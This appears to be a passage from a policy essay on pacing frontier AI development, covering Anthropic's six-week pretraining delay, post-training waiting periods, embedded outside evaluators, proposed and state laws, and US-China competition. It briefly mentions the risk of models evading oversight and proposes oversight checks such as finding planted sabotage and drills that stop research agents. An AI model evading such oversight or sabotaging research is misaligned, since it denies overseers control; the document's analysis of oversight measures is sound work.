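In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. That is a legitimate basis, and more cautious than waiting for proof. But estimates of the speed-up vary so much that a company could probably have justified an estimate below a limit of two for several months if it had wanted to.

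### The size of the restraints so far

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

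The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree about its size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues, and the later training run can presumably use what researchers learn in the meantime.

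That estimate covers only how much the delay slows AI down and leaves out any improvement in the next model's safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, the delay will have done far more good than slowing AI by three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) adds that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work, which could matter more than the delay.

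Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, with power for an agency to lengthen it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates don't independently confirm Lifland's:

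| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

All of these figures assume that companies keep up the wait from one model to the next.

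Gould and Bostock explain that a wait delays a company only a little, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would let a company work 1.3 times as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken about 46 days with the new model, so it loses about 14 days. If the new model would have doubled the pace, the company would lose 30 days. The waiting period therefore holds a company back most when a new model is a large advance, which is useful because that is also when people most need time to study it.

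In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. A 126-day delay is about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Lifland is kinder, calling the experiment non-negligible and good practice for longer waits. A company that has never held back a new model doesn't know which of its teams will ask for exceptions, so practice does have some value.

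### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders need a way to check that a company is keeping such promises. Their access has improved quickly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers had to trust the company not to use these powers.

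Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff received access much like an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the bank. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

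METR's study of Anthropic's research speed shows both the value and the limits of this access. Mowshowitz reports that the company shared data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outside experts might interpret it differently if they could see it.

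Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report and endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Letting officials read it confidentially would protect trade secrets from competitors while giving someone with legal authority access to the evidence. Assessors, who are inside the company because it invited them, have no such authority. They can warn the public, but they can't stop a training run.

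### Binding rules and their critics

Amodei has preferred to spread good practice through a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a precaution and others copy it to win staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the method but finds Anthropic's own standard woefully inadequate. He also points out that the company encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety.

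*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is an open letter signed, at the latest count, by 1,386 people at the leading AI companies. They warn that automated research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask for a slowdown itself, which probably made the letter easier to sign. One signatory comments that pacing will work only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

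Amodei goes further and outlines a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit resident evaluators.
- The waiting period would act as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
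- The government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities had outgrown its safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Amodei opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian governments would build advanced AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely.

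Lifland supports the assessments, testing, resident evaluators and power to block, but expects decisions about blocking to be contentious because risk assessment is still immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit requires less judgement than deciding whether safety has kept up with capability. It is also cruder, because it would hold back careful and careless companies equally.

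David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can host evaluators and wait for licensed testers more easily than a small one. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, also run large companies. But a waiting period would most hurt the company with the best new model, so a company trying to protect its lead would hardly choose one. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as New York does by applying its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

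Delay also harms people. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could help to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a waiting period delayed cures by 126 days for diseases that kill 10 million people a year, about 3.5 million people would die who might have lived. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the chance that everyone dies by 0.04 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. On these assumptions, a short delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. A ten-year pause would have to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point, which is still not much if the danger is as large as many researchers fear. Delay is much harder to justify if nobody uses the extra time well, or if a less careful developer takes the lead.

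### Rivals who don't slow down

A law could bind all American companies, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would set the American companies back 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all office work. They would probably still be ahead after that delay. They would lose their lead if they took the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk, unless China slowed down too.

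Amodei would keep controls on chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz supports three bills that would tighten control over chips, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, so no plausible lead would be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

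An agreement would require a way to catch cheats. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that it uses equipment with many ordinary purposes, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That promise commits Anthropic to little while nobody can verify such a pause. It would mean more with a working method of verification, which the employees also asked the government to help build.

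### What the law reaches inside a company

Most AI rules apply when a company offers a model to the public. Bodkin and colleagues note that such rules miss the risks of automated research, because companies use their models internally first.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the developers write the assessments themselves, and the law gives the state no power to halt a training run.

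From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits begin in 2028, and AI may be doing much more of the research by then.

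The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies for the models they place on the European market. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout such a model's life, including its development, so the code covers internal use of a model that a company intends to sell. But according to the Act's preamble, these duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The rules might therefore not cover a model that a company keeps solely for research.

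This gap matters more as companies hold back their strongest models. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but the company can still use it for research. Amodei's proposal would close the gap by requiring an assessment before internal use, but Congress hasn't passed it.

### Signs that the conditions hold

If people are keeping their understanding, pass rates on random comprehension audits at several companies should hold steady as AI takes on more of the research. Staff should also be able to find planted sabotage without being told where to look, and to explain a system's failures without asking another AI. Falling pass rates would be a clear warning, especially in the teams that had automated the most. As of October 2026, no leading company had published measures of how well its staff understood their agents' work.

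A company could test its authority over its research agents with a drill. Outside assessors would ask it, without warning, to stop all of them, then record how long this took, which agents kept running and whether staff could continue the most important work themselves. A company that couldn't manage without its agents for a day would be unlikely to stop them for a month in an emergency.

Drills can't show whether a company will obey a limit when obeying is expensive. Testing that would take a real case in which an assessor or regulator objected to a valuable model, the company withheld it from internal research as well as from customers, and its competitors had to follow the same rule. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small step towards this, but the company chose both the standard and the length of the delay. A delay that somebody else imposed and that lasted until the safety work was finished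 would be stronger evidence.
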